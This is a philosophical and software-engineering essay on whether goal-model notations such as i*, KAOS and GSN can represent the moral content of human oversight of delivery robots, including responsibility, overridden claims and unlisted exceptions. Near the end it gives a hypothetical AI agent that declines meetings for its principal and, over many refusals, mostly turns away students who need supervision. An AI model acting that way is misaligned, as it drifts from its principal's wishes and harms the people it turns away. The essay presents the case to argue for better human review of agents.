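The low numbers in the last row of the table are more striking than any difference between the columns. On average, participants found about one defect in twenty with the standard symbols and one in fifteen with the new ones. Only 2 of the 12 people in the standard group and 7 of the 30 in the other group found any defect. The numbers were low partly because of the task. The defects were violations of the notation's rules, which people new to it could hardly be expected to know, and the researchers did not tell participants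 what sort of defect to look for.

Still, a company should not show a goal model to passers-by and treat their silence as approval. The results also count against the idea that a manager can tell at a glance whether the supervisor has discretion because her dependency is drawn as a cloud rather than a hexagon. A manager may see that the shapes differ without knowing what the difference implies.

A similar experiment could test whether readers notice moral defects, which matter more for values than violations of grammar. The researchers could plant such defects in a diagram of the robot, for example by deleting the passer-by's dependency for privacy or by replacing the supervisor's order with a classifier's label. The diagram would still be grammatically correct but would leave out something that people care about. Novices might find these defects more easily than violations of grammar, because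 they would need to know about pavements rather than i*. The experiment could also include a KAOS version and a page of ordinary text, to test whether a diagram helps at all.

### What would a test of oversight involve?

None of these studies measured whether a supervisor is more likely to stop a system when she should if the system has been modelled well. To find out, the robot company could ask some teams to design the supervisor's workplace with a goal model and others to design it without one. It would then stage incidents on a closed course and count how often the supervisors stopped the robot.

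Before the trial, a panel that included passers-by would have to decide which incidents gave moral reason to stop. Some of those incidents should produce no alert, like the sick man with a gap beside him, because otherwise the trial would test only the cases that the software already handles. The trial should also include incidents that produce an alert when there is no reason to stop, so that a supervisor who stopped every time would not get a perfect score.

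The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose supervisors stop the robot in 85 per cent of the relevant incidents under one design and in 95 per cent under another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the company would need about 140 incidents for each design, assuming the incidents are independent. It would also need several teams for each method, because with only one team for each, a difference in results could be due to the teams rather than the methods.

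Counting stops would cover only tracking. To assess tracing, the company could interview the designers, managers and supervisors separately after each incident, and ask what the robot could do and who should answer for its actions. If each named someone else, there would be a responsibility gap even if the robot had stopped in time.

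## Which moral content is lost, and could a better notation keep it?

Such a trial might show that supervisors stop the robots more often when they should if their workplace was designed from a goal model. The diagrams could still leave out moral matters that nobody thought to count. Five of these deserve a closer look because they need different remedies.

A new element clutters a diagram, but it is worth adding when people need to search for it or when its absence should look like a mistake, as a KAOS goal without an agent does. If the content differs from case to case and only a human reader will use it, a written annotation is enough. Some content cannot go into a diagram because nobody knows it yet.

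### Wanted or justified?

Under its tracking norm, the robot yields when the supervisor "has moral reason" to stop it. This phrase could refer to a motivating reason, which is what somebody acts on, or a normative reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of acting. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) gives the example of Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If the day stays dry, she had a motivating reason but no normative one.

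A supervisor can be wrong about the facts, as Alida is when she stops the robot because she mistakes a shop dummy for a man lying on the pavement. A supervisor can also be wrong about what the facts give her reason to do. For example, she might see that people are kneeling around a sick man but think that a late parcel matters more.

Veluwenkamp complains that researchers on meaningful human control have mostly had motivating reasons in mind. He thinks this undermines their account, because its plausibility comes from Fischer and Ravizza's work on responsibility. A drug addict with an irresistible craving acts on motivating reasons all the time, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons she has to stop. By the same argument, a robot that faithfully carried out a supervisor's mistaken priorities would not be under meaningful human control. This conflicts with the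 view of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who hold that a weapon can satisfy the tracking condition by following a commander's wrong reasons.

If Veluwenkamp is right, i* is wrong to start from what actors want. Goals and qualities appear in an i* diagram because some actor wants them, so the diagram leaves out good reasons that nobody has voiced. Suppose the robots' route passes a hospice and the noise disturbs people who are dying. If no interviewer visits the hospice, the model will include the company's wish for punctual deliveries but not the noise.

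One reply is that a machine should not always require good reasons. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Kozlovski suggests that designers could exclude a passenger's choice of destination from what the car assesses. A defender of Veluwenkamp could answer more directly that people's right to run their own lives is a normative reason to take them where they ask. On this view, a record of what people want is still useful because wants often give other people reasons, but the modeller has to say which wants do so, and for whom.

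Veluwenkamp himself points out a problem with the "for whom". Some reasons are agent-relative, such as my reason to visit a woman because she is *my* mother. Others are agent-neutral, such as the happiness that a visit would produce, which is a reason for anybody who could produce it. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. On this view, the sick man's comfort is as much a reason for the programmer as for the supervisor. No set of moral reasons belongs to the supervisor in particular, so knowing that the robot tracks these reasons does not help determine who is responsible. Proponents of the tracking condition could reject such moral theories, but many people hold them. Proponents could also return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but they would then lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's account.

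Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose a solution in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which concerns AI agents that take long series of small actions, too many for a person to approve one by one. The person in charge therefore writes a "normative agenda" beforehand, setting out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back. In their example, the head of a research group has an agent that answers her letters. She must keep unpublished work confidential because she belongs to an institution that requires it. Everybody may have some reason to respect confidentiality, but the agenda includes it as *her* reason, which she has through her role.

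This suits KAOS rather well, because its agents are roles, and a role is the right thing to name when specifying whose reasons the robot should track. It is a defect, though, when the company is looking for an actual person to answer for the robot.

A symbol for "justified" would achieve little, since modellers would attach it to whatever they already favoured. It is better to annotate a want with the reasons it should count, and to turn any contested reasons into GSN claims with supporting arguments that critics can challenge. People would still have to argue about whether the reasons are good, whatever the notation.

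### A name on a link

Tom, who passed the company's test in March, takes over Mariam's evening shift. In April the programmers updated the detection software so that it no longer raises an alert for people lying down, because sunbathers had been causing false alarms. Nobody told Tom. In the KAOS model, the responsibility link still runs from "supervisor" to the decision goal, and the goal that every supervisor is trained still counts as met.

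Tracing requires more than this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a general who has to decide whether to deploy an autonomous weapon. Following Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, they say she would have to consider, among other things, how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with it. They conclude that a procedure requiring commanders to assess all this does not show that they can. Nor does a strict legal duty ensure that commanders will see the weapon's actions as their own, because people who rely heavily on computers may feel less responsible for what follows.

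A person also needs a fair chance to act. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, with a safety driver on board. Kozlovski says that naming the safety driver or a software engineer as the responsible person would not achieve tracing, because the system must also give that person suitable training and a feasible way to act on the responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give an imaginary example of how easily a company can fail to do this. A car's driver must stay alert and take over on request, but the manufacturer advertises how much the car does by itself, and the car never checks whether the driver is paying attention.

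Part of the duty falls on the operator. Before a flight, a pilot is supposed to check, or have somebody check, whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must not make this check impossible or unduly difficult. In Tom's case, the company would have to tell supervisors what each update changes and let them refuse a shift they cannot supervise properly.

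An advocate of GSN could point out that the argument about Mariam already contained a claim about her understanding, with evidence beneath it, and that the April update is a defeater for the same claim about Tom. But the company needs both a claim about understanding and a link that commits the person to the goal. GSN has no link that commits a person to anything, and the KAOS link commits an agent to a goal without any claim about understanding.

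A new element is justified here. It could be an "answers for" link that runs from a named person to the *whole* tracing norm, and not to one of the subgoals into which KAOS divides it. The link would be incomplete without references to three things:

- evidence that the person understands the current version of the system;
- the person's own acceptance of the role;
- evidence that the person has the time and authority to act.

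Each software update would cancel the first reference until somebody renewed it. After every update or rota change, the company could then search for norms that nobody is accountable for, and the results would include Tom's shift.

The link should also show what kind of responsibility the person is taking on. Kozlovski distinguishes being open to blame, being able to explain a decision, and making a decision that expresses one's own values. Suppose the company adds a program that recommends "stop" or "go on", and Tom follows a bad recommendation. He can explain why he trusted the program but not why it gave that recommendation. Kozlovski says a hiring manager in this position has effectively become a messenger for the system's verdict.

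Even a complete link would not prove that Tom understands the robot, because he could pass the test, sign the form and still be confused on the night.

### Values without a common unit

The robots can reach a block of flats by two streets. If they take the narrow one, housebound residents get their medicines sooner, but wheelchair users find robots in their way. If they take the wide one, the pavement stays clear and the medicines come later. An analyst gives each route invented scores out of 10:

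| Route | Prompt medicines | Clear pavement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow street | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Wide street | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The narrow street wins. If the analyst scores the pavement out of 20 instead, its scores become 6 and 12, the totals become 14 and 16, and the wide street wins. Only the unit has changed, and each route is still better in the same respect as before.

Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. People can still choose sensibly between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, we can correctly judge that one thing is better than another without being able to measure how much better. Kozlovski's example is justice, which has no unit. An immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is still less just than one with fair quotas. Similarly, if the robots on the narrow street put somebody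 in hospital every week, we could judge the wide street better without a unit.

A ranking assumes less than a sum does, but it still assumes that one option is better overall or that the two are equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz doubted this. He imagined a person choosing between careers in law and as a clarinettist, and thought it possible that neither was better, although nobody would seriously claim that they had exactly the same value. If the two streets were exactly equal, any improvement to one would settle the choice. New tyres that brought the medicines five seconds sooner would hardly settle it for somebody torn between the routes, so the routes were not equal to begin with.

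The routes may still be comparable. In *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) argued that things of value can always be compared, and in more ways than people commonly suppose. She later called options like the two careers "on a par", which she treated as a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. Raz and Chang disagree about what to call such cases, but on either view an ordinary ranking cannot represent them.

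The best defence of goal models is that the company can set limits instead of calculating sums. For example, no resident may wait more than four hours for medicine, and no wheelchair user may have to leave the pavement. Each limit needs only its own scale, so the company doesn't need a common unit. This is only a partial answer, because the limits don't settle the choice if both routes meet both limits, or if neither route does.

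Somebody then has to choose, and Kozlovski describes two accounts of how a person can do this rationally. In the first, the terms of the comparison are vague, and the chooser adopts one of several acceptable ways to make them precise, such as a narrower meaning of "good service". In the second, Chang's, the chooser commits to one of the options and so creates a new reason for it. A company that commits itself to wheelchair users has a reason to choose the wide street, and it should expect people to remind it of that commitment.

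A reader of the model needs to know that the reasons did not settle the decision and that somebody then made a choice. Kozlovski's example is a program that recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B. If the doctor knows only that A's age counted in A's favour, she cannot justify the recommendation, because other facts favoured B. He notes a proposal that programs should make no recommendation in such cases, but if such cases are common, the program may be of little use.

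No new symbol is needed. The modeller can keep the scores in separate columns, leave out the total, and add a note saying who chose the route and what they committed to. The difficult part is leaving out the total when the software can add up the columns automatically.

### After a justified choice

Two alerts reach Mariam in the same second, and she has time to stop only one robot. Robot 3 is about to hit a woman on crutches at the top of some steps, and robot 8 is about to hit a man on level ground. She stops robot 3. Robot 8 knocks the man over and he breaks his wrist. Everyone, including the man, agrees that she chose correctly, but he still wants to complain to the company.

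The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that some moral conflicts leave a remainder. The outweighed claim still matters, and it may still call for regret, an explanation or some kind of amends. In one of his best-known cases, a captain tells Jim to select one prisoner to be shot, and says that all of them will be shot if he refuses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention the case for a different purpose, citing Frances Kamm's view that responsibility traces back to the captain, who created a situation in which Jim had only tragic choices. The robot company is less wicked than the captain, but it did decide that Mariam should watch twelve robots. Blaming the company for her predicament does not settle what the injured man should receive, or from whom.

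Obstacle analysis allows the company to weaken the norm by exempting simultaneous alerts. If it does, the man's injury falls outside the norm and no goal in the model has failed. The designers of the sensor network did something similar when they removed the patient's limit on outdoor tracking. Their rules then contained no record that she had lost anything.

Some utilitarians would say that nothing is missing. If stopping robot 3 was the best thing to do, then Mariam met her only obligation, and regret is useful only if it makes people more careful next time. The company can take this view, but few people would think it a satisfactory answer to the man with the broken wrist.

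A better reply is that a KAOS modeller can write the amends down as a goal:

Injured ⇒ ◊≤3d Contacted

The company should adopt the goal "Whenever a robot injures somebody, a manager contacts that person within three days", but the goal has two weaknesses. It covers only losses that somebody foresaw, so a man who was badly frightened but not hurt will hear nothing. It also isn't linked to the norm that was overridden, so a new manager who wants to cut costs could replace the call with an automatic message, or delete the goal, without learning from the model that the company owes the man anything.

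Baum and colleagues describe a form of responsibility that suits his case, "strict moral answerability", which applies to the person who sets an AI agent's agenda. She must answer for what the agent does even if she is not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. On this account, a manager can owe the man an explanation without having made a mistake, and the company need not invent a mistake to apologise.

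This loss does call for a new element. When a modeller resolves a conflict, the norm that gives way should stay in the diagram, marked "overridden". The mark would link to the people whose claim gave way, the reason, and whatever the company now owes them. An annotation would work less well because the company needs to search for and count these marks. If 24 of the 30 claims overridden in a year belong to wheelchair users, a reviewer who sees the 24 together has grounds to suspect that the decisions are unfair as a whole, even if each one was reasonable.

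### The case that nobody listed

If the company wants the robots to deal with a collapsed man without waiting for an order, it might write a simple rule that they halt when people are kneeling on the pavement ahead. But if a robot is carrying a defibrillator that a nurse in the group has sent for, the kneeling people are a reason for it to keep going until it reaches them.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism in ethics, holds that reasons in general behave this way. As Baum and colleagues describe his view, the same feature can count for an action in one situation and against it in another, depending on the other facts. If he is right, nobody can write a complete code of conduct, because no finite list of conditions fixes when a feature counts and in which direction.

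A modeller can add the exception to the KAOS goal:

Kneeling ∧ ¬Defibrillator ⇒ ◊≤10s Halted

But the defibrillator may be for somebody else, further down the street. Then the robot should halt after all, unless it can get past without anybody having to move. Each discovery makes the condition longer. John Horty's theory of reasons, which Baum and colleagues adopt, is tidier because it treats reasons as defaults, which hold unless something defeats them, and records which default defeats which. "Halt for kneeling people" can stay as it is, and "drive on with a defibrillator they have asked for" takes priority over it. The "unless" clauses in SLEEC, the rule language of the sensor network, serve the same purpose. Both are good ways to write down exceptions, and a reader can see that the original reason still exists, but people still have to think of the exceptions first.

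An opponent of particularism could object that the underlying reason never changed. The robot should do what is best for the sick man, which usually means keeping away and in this case means hurrying. This may well be right, in which case the example does not refute moral principles, but it gives the modeller little help. The software can check for kneeling people and a defibrillator but not for what is best for the sick man, so the conditions in the model have to mention things like kneeling. The list of such conditions has no obvious end, whoever is right about the nature of morality. Baum and colleagues adopt particularism only as a working assumption, which would prove false if repeated revisions of an agenda settled into a stable set of general rules.

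The most promising reply is that the rules can hand an unlisted case to a person. The normative agenda of Baum and colleagues includes conditions for doing so, such as an uncertain agent, a new situation or high stakes. KAOS can express the handover as an ordinary goal, such as that the software alerts the supervisor within 2 seconds whenever it meets a case outside its rules.

This approach is weak because it relies on the software to recognise when a case is outside its rules. The robot registered no uncertainty about the sick man and the gap beside him. Baum and colleagues cite experiments by Kilov and others in which language models did well on neatly packaged moral problems, but had trouble picking out the morally relevant features when these were buried in irrelevant detail. Most of the detail on a pavement is irrelevant, so a robot there could have the same trouble.

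For this reason, handing over to the supervisor should not depend only on whether the robot registers uncertainty. Passers-by could have a button that calls her, and she could check on robots that have raised no alert. The company could also have people review a random sample of recordings in which a robot drove past somebody without raising an alert. If they reviewed 300 and found none in which the robot should have stopped, the company could be about 95 per cent confident that such mistakes occur in fewer than 1 in 100 of these cases. Finding a single mistake would be more useful than the percentage, because it would show the modeller an exception to add.

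No notation can repair this loss, because the missing content is a judgement that nobody has made yet. A model can still record who will make it, and the company can make sure she supervises few enough robots to do it properly.

### Is it enough to make the choices visible?

A defender of goal models could accept all of this and still defend them. An architect's drawing does not need to contain the case for wide doors, because anyone who objects to a narrow door can point to it on the drawing. Similarly, a goal model does not need to contain moral reasoning as long as it shows people what the designers chose, so that they can dispute it.

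This defence works only when the model records the choice being defended. A KAOS diagram keeps the supervisor's moral reasons above the button that replaced them, so a critic who thinks the button is a poor substitute can see where to object. But the method can also remove the record of a choice. Once the company has weakened the norm to exclude simultaneous alerts, the injured man can read the whole model and find no decision to complain about. For the argument from visibility to succeed, the notation therefore needs something like the "overridden" mark, and at least a note wherever the reasons did not settle the choice.

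Some wrongs also appear only across many choices. The research-group leader's agent declines meetings on her behalf, each time for a good reason, such as a scheduling conflict or a request from someone she doesn't know. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would be appalled by this pattern, but she could approve each refusal without noticing it. Baum and colleagues therefore want people to inspect what an agent has done over many actions and then revise the agenda. A goal model drawn before deployment cannot show such a pattern, even if it shows each choice clearly.

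Baum and colleagues point out that affected people can contest a decision only if some institution recognises their right to be heard and they have the resources to use it. A passer-by has neither when the company keeps its model on an internal server, and publishing the model would help only those who understand its notation. The city could change this by requiring the company, as a condition of the robots' pavement permit, to explain its overridden claims in ordinary language, pay for an independent adviser whom residents can consult, and reply to each objection under a manager's name.
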